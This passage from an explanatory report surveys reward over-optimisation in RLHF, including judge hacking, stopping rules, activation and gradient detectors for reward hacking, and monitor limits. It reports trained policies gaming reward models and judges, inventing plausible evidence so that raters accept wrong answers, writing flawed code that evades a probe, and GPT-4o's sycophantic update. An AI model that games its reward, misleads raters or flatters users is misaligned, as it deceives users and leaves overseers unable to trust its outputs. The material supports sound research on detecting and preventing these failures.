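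A stronger judge is probably also harder to fool. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained policies against LLM judges in 12 policy-judge pairings. The better a judge was at separating right answers from wrong ones, the less deeply the policy fooled it, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The estimate is imprecise (interval −0.94 to −0.14), and it concerns judges that supplied the reward. Strength alone also doesn't make a judge independent. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that policies trained on one judge could win undeserved scores from others.

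Benchmarks with known answers avoid this problem, because a wrong answer to a mathematics question is wrong however well the policy presents it. But they test only part of what the policy does. DeepSeek's programming benchmark, for example, couldn't show how the policy's general advice had changed, and steady benchmark scores are weak evidence that the tone or honesty of the answers hasn't worsened.

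Benchmark scores can also rise without the policy learning anything new. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's choice of words less random, so the policy gives its most likely answer more often. This effect explained most of the early rise in accuracy on the training problems in the four runs that *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* checked for it. When the policies always chose the most likely next token, training against a judge did not detectably improve their accuracy on held-out problems in any of the 12 combinations. Scoring every checkpoint with this deterministic decoding helps a developer distinguish real progress from a loss of randomness.

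### How many human comparisons it takes

Anthropic describes human comparison of checkpoints as the rigorous test, but a slow and expensive one. The cost depends mostly on how small a decline the developer wants to detect.

Suppose people compare responses from a later checkpoint with responses from an earlier one, and the later checkpoint wins with true probability p. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and only a 5% chance of reporting one when the checkpoints are equally good. The number of comparisons required is about

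n = ( (1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))) / (0.5 − p) )².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. This gives:

| True win rate of the later checkpoint | Comparisons required |
|---|---|
| 40% | 190 |
| 45% | 780 |
| 47% | 2,200 |
| 49% | 19,600 |

With 2,500 comparisons, the figure given earlier, a true win rate of 52% is exactly two standard errors above 50%. A test of that size would detect the difference only about half the time. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 4,900 comparisons.

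Checking ten checkpoints with 2,200 comparisons each would take 22,000 comparisons, as many as Anthropic's whole online batch. If labellers are careless or undecided and choose at random in half of the comparisons, the observed win rate moves halfway to 50%, and the developer needs four times as many comparisons.

The differences that take the most comparisons to detect also matter least. On the invented reinforcement-learning curve used earlier (a = 1, b = 0.3), gold reward is 2.6 at d = 5, 3.1 at d = 10 and 2.0 at d = 20. If gold reward is on the Bradley–Terry scale, the checkpoint at d = 10 would beat the one at d = 5 about 62% of the time and the one at d = 20 about 74% of the time. Detecting these differences takes about 125 and 30 comparisons respectively, so about 155 human judgements would show that the peak lies between d = 5 and d = 20.

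Distinguishing the peak at d = 10.3 from d = 13 would take about 3,300 comparisons, but choosing d = 13 would lose only 3% of the gain. Real projects would need more comparisons, because responses vary in quality from prompt to prompt, which pulls win rates towards 50%. A developer with a small labelling budget still learns more from a few widely spaced checkpoints than from neighbouring ones.

### Stopping after two falls

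Automatic evaluators can score many more checkpoints, but their scores vary by chance, so the developer needs a rule for deciding when a fall is real. EvalStop, which Zhang and colleagues tested on their simulated computing service, ends a run when the held-out score has fallen at two evaluations in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint.

In the main simulation, 98% of the RLHF runs that EvalStop ended were over-optimising (its precision). It ended 99% of the over-optimising runs (its recall) and 1.5% of the healthy ones (its false-positive rate). The share of the service's computing time used for training past the peak fell from 34.5% to 26.9%.

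These figures come from a simulation that trained no language models and used artificial curves with the rise and fall built in. The held-out score was true quality plus random noise, so the evaluator shared no mistakes with the reward model. The results show that a simple rule can find a peak through noise when the evaluator is sound, but they are not evidence that a real benchmark or judge would be sound. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is to replay the rule on records of real training runs.

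The rule worked less well as the noise increased. For comparison with the noise levels below, quality in the over-optimising runs fell by between 0.10 and 0.30 after the peak:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Precision | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 97% | 98% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 91% | 89% | 7% |
| 0.08 | 85% | 77% | 12% |
| 0.12 | 81% | 70% | 14% |

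The noise was independent across checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues expect more false positives if the noise is correlated, as it may be when every checkpoint is tested on the same benchmark questions.

More frequent evaluation also saved more computing time. Evaluating after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned time, compared with 10% at the default interval of 15% and less than 1% at an interval of 30%. The rule needs two evaluations after the peak before it can stop a run. If a policy peaks 65% of the way through and the evaluations come at 30%, 60% and 90%, only one follows the peak, so the rule cannot stop the run early. A late stop wastes computing time but does little harm to the final policy, because the developer still has the best checkpoint.

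Requiring two falls was a compromise. In the simulation, EvalStop ended 127 of the 200 jobs when it required one fall, 93 when it required two, and 2 when it required four.

The low false-positive rate also depends on the healthy runs continuing to improve. In a run that has levelled off, any three consecutive scores will be in falling order one time in six by chance. Over six evaluations, the chance of two successive falls somewhere is about 52%. Stopping such a run does no harm, since it has nothing left to gain. But a developer who treats every stop as a case of over-optimisation will often be wrong, and may blame the reward model when the run had only levelled off.

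### How an evaluator wears out

An evaluator that supplies no reward can still influence the policy, because the developer uses it to choose checkpoints and settings. Suppose a run produces 20 checkpoints of equal quality, and the evaluator's scores have random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The developer loses nothing by choosing the checkpoint with the highest score, but that score will overstate its quality by about 1.9 points on average.

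Picking the highest-scoring of 20 checkpoints can make a flat run look as if it peaked and then declined, because noise tends to inflate the chosen checkpoint's score while the other 19 score close to the true value on average. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes this bias, since the new score is as likely to be too low as too high.

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of checkpoints compared. It is about 2.5 points for the best of 100 and 3.2 for the best of 1,000. A team could easily reach 1,000 checkpoints by trying several learning rates and KL penalties over several rounds. When the checkpoints differ in true quality, part of the winner's lead is real. If true quality varies as much as the noise does, half of the lead is real on average, by the same formula that describes a reward model with random errors.

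New prompts don't correct a consistent bias in an LLM judge. If the judge favours confident answers, choosing settings by its scores favours those that produce confident answers. This pressure is much weaker than in reinforcement learning, where the score for every response changes the policy directly, but it accumulates as the team keeps tuning against the same judge, and after enough tuning the model has been optimised for the judge's scores as well.

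Public tests of reward models may already have become less reliable in this way. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor to RewardBench, built mostly from previously unpublished prompts. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on the new test. Much of the drop must come from the test being harder, because it asks for the best of four responses instead of two. But scores on the two tests also agreed less well for other developers' reward models than for the team's own, which may be a sign that those developers had tuned their models to the original test.

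*Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, raises the same suspicion. Of the four reward models it compares, Athene-RM-70B came last on the RewardBench benchmark and first on RMB. The team warns that optimising for one benchmark may make a reward model worse on others. But benchmarks test different skills, so a difference in ranking doesn't prove that anyone over-optimised.

### Keeping an evaluator useful

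One remedy is to rotate evaluators, using a different one to choose the checkpoint in each round. A policy that benefited from one evaluator's bias toward lists may then lose that advantage under the next. Within a round, the developer has to compare checkpoints using the same evaluator, because scores from different evaluators aren't on the same scale. Rotation doesn't correct a bias that all the evaluators share.

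Another option is to reserve a final test. The developer chooses a checkpoint with cheap evaluators, then tests it once on prompts not used in any earlier decision. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends that this test include held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. If the checkpoint does badly and the developer chooses another, the test has become part of the selection, so the next candidate needs new prompts.

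A few human labels can also improve a cheap evaluator such as an LLM judge. LLM judges often pass an agent that describes its work fluently but has failed the task. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, used a small set of attempts with known outcomes to rewrite a judge's instructions, leaving the judge itself unchanged. On customer-service tasks, the share of failed attempts that the judge passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%.

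That improvement amounts to three attempts, and the judge's overall agreement with the true outcomes did not improve significantly. The true outcomes came from checking a database, which a developer can't do for open-ended advice, so people would have to label those responses. They would also need to label responses from recent checkpoints, since a judge that works well on early responses may miss a trick the policy learned later.

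Human labels are most valuable where the automatic evaluators disagree. If a held-out reward model's scores peak at d = 15 and an LLM judge's peak at d = 8, a few hundred human comparisons between those two checkpoints may show which one to keep. If they don't, the two are probably close enough in quality that either will do.

### Do reward model benchmarks predict training results?

A developer would save much of this effort if testing the reward model before training could predict how the policy will turn out. The Qwen team concluded from repeated experiments that current benchmarks can't do this, and that a higher score doesn't necessarily lead to a better policy. The team published no figures for this claim, but other researchers have measured how benchmark scores relate to policy quality.

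*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of training a policy on it. The researchers used ten reward models that differed in how many of their training labels were wrong. Each model served as the gold standard for the other nine, giving 90 pairs of gold model and proxy. For each pair, the researchers measured the gain from training a policy on the proxy as a share of the gain from training on the gold model. The rank correlation between this share and the proxy's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

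For PPO, accuracy was most predictive when the test compared preferred responses from near the top of the quality range with rejected ones from the middle. This fits the earlier finding that heavy optimisation depends on the reward model's accuracy at the top of the scale. For best-of-n, comparisons between middling and poor responses were more predictive. Accuracy was also more predictive when the test included more responses to each prompt.

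Malik and colleagues found a similar contrast between the two methods. Across 113 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of best-of-16 answers. They then trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies that all averaged around 60.

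The exceptions were reward models built from a different model than the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts. Several of these had top benchmark scores but produced much worse policies. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of downloading the reward model itself. Their results describe the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so the results don't show whether the higher-scoring reward models would have allowed longer training before quality fell.

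Other studies found weaker relationships. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) introduces a test of how well reward models follow individual users' preferences. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports on four policies, each trained against 13 reward models, with another reward model as the gold standard. The correlations compare as follows:

| Study | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
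| *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | 0.87 | Little relation among decent reward models |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* | – | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

The 0.87 is an ordinary correlation and the others are rank correlations, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The 0.61 for PPO is probably relatively high partly because the reward models in that experiment all started from the same language model and differed mainly in label noise. Reward models from different developers differ in many ways that accuracy doesn't measure.

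The spread of a reward model's scores also matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy improves slowly if the reward model gives its responses nearly equal scores. A reward model that scores three responses 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 may rank them perfectly, but training on those scores will shift the policy only slowly towards the best one. The same reward model can give one policy's responses well-separated scores and another's nearly equal ones, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

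Some errors also matter more than others. Reinforcement learning of this kind makes a response more likely if it scores above the policy's current average, and less likely if it scores below. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* therefore proposes a measure of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if every rejected response scores below that average. The new measure usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation never reached 0.4.

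In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against two judges that explain their verdicts, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The judges' scores on three reward model benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 points, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. However, regular tests on general knowledge, science, coding and instruction following showed that the policy trained against Qwen3-14B improved throughout, while the one trained against RRM-32B collapsed.

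RRM-32B had more often reached correct verdicts for the wrong reasons than Qwen3-14B had. On one benchmark, 59% of its correct verdicts came with reasoning that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A judge might, for example, prefer a kind reply to a cold one because the kind reply used bullet points, and a policy trained on such verdicts can learn to add bullet points instead of being kind. Two runs can't establish that flawed reasoning caused the collapse, but checking a judge's reasons is easy enough to do before training. In this case the developer would still have needed the regular tests of the policy to know when to stop.

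## Can over-optimisation be detected from inside the training run?

A developer can detect some over-optimisation without an outside judge of quality, because a policy that exploits its reward model often starts giving responses unlike its earlier ones. The change can show up in the reward model's internal representation, in disagreement between reward models, in simple statistics such as length, or in the policy's activations and gradients. These signals catch gross failures such as endless repetition, but there is much less evidence that they give warning before quality starts to fall.

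### A reward model with a bottleneck

A standard reward model represents a response as a vector of thousands of numbers and computes the score from them. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, force this vector through a bottleneck of about 128 numbers. For each number, an encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The model draws a random value from that normal distribution, and a small network turns the draws into a score. The training loss is

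Bradley–Terry loss + β · (KL divergence of the encoder's distributions from a standard normal).

This β is unrelated to the penalty on the policy. If the encoder gives one of its numbers a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every response, that number carries no information about the response and adds nothing to the loss. A mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a divergence of about 2.3 nats from that distribution. Training therefore keeps a detail of the response only if it improves the prediction of labellers' choices enough to offset what it adds to the loss.

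InfoRM's bottleneck is meant to remove details irrelevant to preference. Policies trained on InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than those trained on a standard reward model on all 12 datasets tested, although the bottleneck needn't remove length, since length helps predict the choices of labellers who tend to pick longer answers. InfoRM was about as accurate as the standard model on test comparisons like its training data (73.7% against 73.6% for helpfulness), but more accurate on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (46.9% against 40.6%).

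### Stopping on outliers

Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to mark a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. In InfoRM's compressed space, most hacked responses lay far from the SFT model's responses, while normal ones lay among them. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, the 2025 extension, found the same pattern with four language models on 15 datasets. A standard reward model's representations are more scattered, and outliers among them did not reliably indicate hacking. A developer who wants to detect hacking this way therefore has to train an InfoRM model, but can use another reward model to supply the reward.

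The 2024 version of the alarm groups the policy's responses into clusters, measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest SFT response, and adds up the distances, weighted by cluster size. In a run against a standard reward model, this index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. The proposed rule stops training when the index changes by more than ten times its average change so far. A steady rise, however large, would never trigger it. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the index lags somewhat and requires responses to a set of test prompts.

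The 2025 version replaces the index with the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP):

1. Compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the SFT responses' compressed vectors.
2. For each of the policy's responses, with compressed vector s, compute D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
3. Find the probability that a response from a normal distribution with this mean and covariance would lie at least as far out. This comes from the chi-squared distribution.
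4. Report the share of responses for which that probability is below 1%.

The Mahalanobis distance, D, measures how far a response is from the mean in standard deviations, allowing for correlations. Suppose each response is described by two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response 2 units from the mean on the first number has a D of 2, while one 0.5 units from the mean on the second has a D of 5. The 1% cut-off in two dimensions is about 3, so only the second response is an outlier, although it is closer to the mean in ordinary distance. In the paper's tests, ordinary distance and cosine distance both failed to separate hacked responses from normal ones.

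An unchanged policy should have a MOP of about 1% if the SFT vectors follow a normal distribution. The team makes this approximately true by discarding SFT responses that lie far out. If each of the 128 dimensions shifts by a little over half a standard deviation, about half of the responses exceed the cut-off, so MOP can be high even when no single feature looks extreme.

In runs against a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. A Llama2-7B run was stopped based on MOP, and GPT-4 compared the resulting policy with the SFT model on prompts from AlpacaFarm and Anthropic's helpfulness data. Stopping on MOP gave a substantially higher win rate than training to the end on the standard reward model, and a higher one than training with a KL penalty.

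The KL penalty may have been a weak baseline on the helpfulness prompts. In the paper's main experiments with the same language model, a policy trained on InfoRM beat the KL-penalised policy on these prompts by 64.4% to 9.9%, with the rest ties, but beat the unpenalised policy by only 58.5% to 13.9%. Comparing MOP with runs stopped at several fixed steps would be more informative, because it would show whether MOP finds the peak or only avoids the late collapse.

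The evidence that MOP gives timely warning is also partly circular. The paper points out that MOP rises when outliers appear in the compressed space, but MOP counts those outliers. GPT-4's labels are independent of the space, but they cover only three obvious faults, which a developer could find by reading a few dozen responses. They don't test whether MOP rises when an answer is fluent and relevant but wrong.

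The 2025 paper also subtracts a multiple of D from the reward, and cites the low MOP of the resulting policies as evidence that they hack less. This evidence is weak because training pushed D down directly. GPT-4's judgements are better evidence. On prompts about harmful requests, the Llama2-7B policy trained with InfoRM and the penalty won 39.2% of comparisons with the policy trained with InfoRM alone, and lost 16.3%. On helpfulness prompts, it won only 28.2% and lost 24.2%.

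### Disagreement as an alarm

Developers can use a group of reward models to check for over-optimisation even if only one supplies the reward. At each checkpoint, they score the policy's responses with every model and track the average variance in scores across models. This might work because, as Afrin and Shihab note, models that perform alike on the training data can give sharply different scores once the policy has moved away from it.

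The raw variance can be misleading. Suppose two reward models rank every response identically, but one's scores are 20% larger. If the policy improves and their scores rise from 1.0 and 1.2 to 5.0 and 6.0, the gap grows from 0.2 to 1.0 and the variance grows 25-fold, although neither model has made a mistake. To avoid this, a developer can subtract each model's score for an SFT response to the same prompt, then divide by the spread of that model's scores on SFT responses.

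Coste and colleagues measured disagreement as the variance of five reward models' scores. They used it as a penalty in the objective and did not test whether it rose before gold reward fell. The penalty discourages the policy from giving responses the models disagree on, so it probably makes disagreement less useful as a warning of over-optimisation. Disagreement also cannot reveal an error that all the models share.

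The alarm also requires keeping several reward models in memory. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes avoiding this by estimating uncertainty from a single trained reward model.

### Length, entropy, repetition and KL distance

Most developers can log these measures at almost no cost:

| Measure | Calculation | Possible warning | Harmless explanation |
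|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Average tokens per response | Steady growth, or many responses at the limit | Answers have become more detailed |
| Entropy | Average of −log probability over sampled tokens | A sharp fall | The policy has become more consistent |
| Repetition | Share of word sequences that occur more than once | A rise | More answers use a fixed format, such as a table |
| KL distance | Average log probability ratio to the SFT model | Faster growth than in earlier runs | Wording has changed without affecting quality |

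Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment has the clearest record of length. Responses averaged 136 tokens at step 5 and about 250 over the second half of training, and the average ended at exactly the 256-token limit. Length probably grew before accuracy fell in this run, since accuracy fell largely because responses reached the limit before giving an answer. But the reward directly favoured length, and the order could be different in a run where length is only a side effect.

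Length has also been a misleading sign of over-optimisation in other experiments. It more than doubled in Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT run, even though the policy beat the SFT model. In Lamparth and colleagues' run with a length penalty, length fell while accuracy got worse.

More complex text statistics may add little. Sahoo and Shenk combined citations, legal terms and length into a "Confidence Theater Score" between 0 and 1, but its scaling made it depend almost entirely on length. The score had little room to rise because it was already 0.84 before training, and it reached 0.98 afterwards. They also checked whether legal citations had a plausible form. Every case name they extracted from the trained model's held-out answers passed, but the check did not test whether the cases exist.

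Entropy falls when a policy collapses, as in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, but it also falls when a policy gives its most likely answer more often, which can raise accuracy. Repetition is a less ambiguous sign of over-optimisation, but it may appear too late. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, repeated headers dominated the answers only late in training, well after the gold score had peaked.

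KL distance alone does not reveal the peak, because without a penalty it grows in much the same way before and after the peak. A sudden acceleration is a good reason to check for unstable training, but a harmful change can add very little KL distance, as in the earlier example of a rare worthless response.

### Reading the policy's activations and gradients

Two detectors from 2026 examine the policy's internal computation instead of its text. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned one copy of a language model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. They recorded both copies' activations during text generation and used sparse autoencoders to convert them into features, only a few of which are active at once. They then trained a simple classifier on these features to tell the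 two copies apart. For a new response, the detector averages the classifier's probabilities over tokens and layers, and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

The detector was tested on copies of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on data containing between 5% and 90% hacking examples. Its F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 when measured against GPT-4o's judgements. The average probability it assigned to hacking also rose with the share of hacking examples, so a developer could plot it across checkpoints. The signal was strongest early in a response for Llama and late for Qwen, so a monitor that checked only the opening would miss much of it in some models.

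None of these copies came from a reinforcement-learning run. The classifier also needs examples of hacking to train on, and a policy may learn a hack unlike any of them.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRIFT, a method that needs fewer labels. For each response, GRIFT computes the gradient that would make the policy more likely to produce it. To keep this manageable, it uses only small adapters in the five layers that change the representation most, then compresses the gradient into a short vector. A clustering algorithm divides the vectors into two groups. An expert, simulated in the experiments by a strong language model, reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group and decides which group shows reward hacking. GRIFT scores every other response based on its distance from the two centres.

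GRIFT was tested at intermediate checkpoints of real reinforcement-learning runs. In the mathematics and programming tasks, the prompt contained a disguised hint that gave away the solution. In the logic task, the policy could guess among a few options. GRIFT detected hacking with an F1 of about 0.8 on logic and programming. An earlier method that cuts the reasoning short and asks for an answer scored about 0.6 on both, and a language model that read the reasoning scored about 0.4 on logic and 0.1 on programming. On mathematics, GRIFT detected hacking from the earliest checkpoints, well before hacking became dominant around step 20.

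GRIFT became less accurate once more than 90% of responses were hacking, because the clustering tends to produce groups of similar size. In a healthy run, the algorithm still returns two groups, and the reader has to recognise that neither is hacking. The tasks also had answers that a program could check, so solving a problem was clearly different from exploiting the hint. The difference is seldom that clear in RLHF. An answer with one unnecessary paragraph, for example, is slightly over-optimised, and it is unclear which group it should belong to.

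### A stopping rule with a guarantee

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a stopping rule that provably prevents over-optimisation if the developer knows roughly how far the proxy reward is from the true one. They studied tasks with a finite number of states and actions. They represented each policy as a point whose coordinates give how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and its corners correspond to policies that never choose at random.

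In this picture a reward function is a direction, and a policy's expected reward is how far its point lies in that direction. Training on the proxy first moves the policy through the interior, straight along the proxy direction. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90°, true reward rises too. When the policy reaches a face, it can't go further in that direction, so it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy reward, and true reward may then fall.

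Let θ be the largest possible angle between the two rewards. If the policy moves at an angle φ to the proxy direction, the proxy rises at cos φ times its maximum rate. In the worst case the path is at an angle of φ + θ to the true reward, so true reward can fall once φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop when

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × maximum rate of proxy gain.

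(The paper's printed pseudocode has this inequality reversed, but its theorem and corollary give it correctly.)

With θ at 30°, sin θ is 0.5, so training stops when the proxy rises at less than half its maximum rate. Along a face at 50° to the proxy, the rate is 64% of the maximum and true reward still rises in the worst case, so training continues. At 70°, the rate is 34% and true reward could fall, so training stops. The rule picks the point with the best worst-case true reward if the rate of proxy gain only decreases along the path. If the rate sometimes increases, the rule may stop at a worse point, but it still prevents true reward from falling.

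Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule in grid worlds, randomly generated tasks and decision trees. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments without early stopping, and in none with it. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, with smaller losses when the angle between the proxy and true rewards was small. In the other experiments, true reward didn't fall even without the rule, so stopping early could only lose reward.

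The angle between the proxy and true rewards is hard to bound for a language model because it gives equal weight to every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each prompt has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and almost all are gibberish that no trained policy would write. People can rate SFT responses to measure the correlation between proxy and true reward on text the SFT model does write. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26°, but only if each response is weighted by its probability under the SFT model. The equally weighted angle could be much larger, and if it exceeds the assumed bound, the guarantee fails.

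Assuming a very large angle is safe but useless, because at 80° the rule stops training as soon as the rate of proxy gain falls 2% below its maximum. The developer would also need to measure how much successive policies differ in how often they take each action. Karwowski and colleagues say that estimating this from samples may take a lot of computation and give noisy results.

They also suggest that when the rule would stop the run, the developer could instead collect more information about the true reward, update the proxy and continue. This fits iterative RLHF well.

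### When unusual responses are better

Most of these signals measure how far a policy has moved from familiar behaviour, but a real improvement also moves it. A proof in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* helps explain the difficulty. If true reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the compressed representation, and the reward model has learned the weights only approximately, a response's true score can be lower than its estimated score by up to an amount proportional to D. The paper uses this result to justify penalising outliers, but the same argument shows that the true score could also be higher than the estimate by up to the same amount.

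For example, if an SFT model answers every medical question immediately, a policy that learns to ask for the patient's age first would give unusual but better responses. In Wahi's five-output example, the policy instead gets worse without producing anything unfamiliar, because it gives an already common output more often.

InfoRM is meant to find a representation in which good responses don't look unusual, and in its tests the normal responses of trained policies stayed close to those of the SFT model. But these tests covered only single rounds of RLHF, with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. After several rounds, the responses of a much better policy might lie far from those of the SFT model even in the compressed space. A developer could recompute μ and Σ each round from responses that labellers had recently preferred, so that improvements people have already approved no longer count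 as outliers.

An alarm can also help a developer decide which responses people should read. Suppose 5% of a policy's responses are bad, and an alarm flags 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. About 46 of every 100 flagged responses would be bad, compared with 5 of every 100 chosen at random. People would still have to read the flagged responses to find out which were bad.

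## What if the human raters or the judge can be misled too?

Every stopping method described so far relies on a measure that the developer treats as the truth, and that measure is usually based on human judgement. If a policy learns to write wrong answers that people accept, human approval can keep rising while the answers get no better or even get worse.

Gao and colleagues' experiments left out this gap between the labels and what people want. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied it directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguished the true reward (whether an answer is right), the human reward (whether a rater with limited time thinks it is right) and the training reward (an automatic stand-in for the rater). Work on over-optimisation mostly concerns policies that raise the training reward with answers people would reject. Wen and colleagues asked whether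 ordinary RLHF also produces wrong answers that people approve.

### Wrong answers that raters accept

The study used two tasks with known answers to check the raters as well as the policy. In the first, the policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, all native English speakers, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the second, the policy wrote a Python program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests.

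The team trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO. For the reading task, it tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' replies. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

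| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. In the first column, raters choosing between two answers ended up doing worse than chance.

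The raters did not seem to be trying less hard on the trained policy's answers. They used the full three minutes on the reading task for both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the SFT model's (558 seconds against 540). Depending on the case, 71% to 90% of raters made more errors on the trained policy's answers.

After training, the answers were harder to fault. The SFT model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, while the trained policy argued consistently and invented more plausible evidence. The trained policy's faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote. In one example, its program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.3% for the SFT model's, but only the trained policy's program passed every test the rater wrote.

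A reward model that predicted the raters better would not have prevented this. The two-test reward correlated with the raters' verdicts on programs at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between raters, while true correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49. The reward reproduced the raters' judgments well, including their habit of checking only simple cases.

Wen and colleagues also failed to detect flawed programs from the model's activations. The classifier they tried had almost perfectly identified such programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on their own policy.

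The size of the effect probably depends on the time limit. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,800 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read, so the raters could only skim it. They were already wrong more than 40% of the time before RLHF. Wen and colleagues also had them judge one answer at a time, and comparing two side by side might expose more errors.

### Stopping on human approval

Suppose half of a policy's answers are right, and raters accept 80% of the right answers and 41% of the wrong ones, as in the first column before training. Overall approval is then 60.5%. If raters come to accept 65% of the wrong answers, approval rises to 72.5% with no change in accuracy. Approval would still be 71% if accuracy fell to 40%, and 65% if every answer were wrong, so a developer who waits for approval to drop below its starting level would never stop this run.

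Hiring more raters doesn't help, because it reduces only the random error in the approval rate. Retraining the reward model may not help either, because if labellers prefer the misleading answers, the next reward model learns to score them highly. The change then looks like progress in the win rates between successive rounds.

A developer can, however, test the raters by mixing in questions with known answers at each checkpoint and measuring how often raters accept a wrong one. By the standards used earlier for human comparisons (an 80% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm), detecting a rise from 41% to 65% takes about 70 wrong answers from each checkpoint. If the rate rises, approval at the later checkpoint can't be compared directly with approval at the earlier one. Wen and colleagues compared only the start and end of training, so their experiment doesn't show how early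 in a run the rate rises.

Later experiments found similar behaviour with automatic scores. In Zhou's mathematics runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose while accuracy stayed flat. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) trained models in four environments with deliberate loopholes. The models learned shortcuts such as claiming too often that their answers were correct. In some cases, the ordinary performance score held steady or improved as the shortcut spread. Some shortcuts became harder to remove once learned.

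### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' approval misled OpenAI about an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that it released in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the balance between them affects the result. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

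Before OpenAI released the update, its offline evaluations, which test personality as well as skills such as mathematics and coding, generally looked good. A small share of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because of the positive signals from users.

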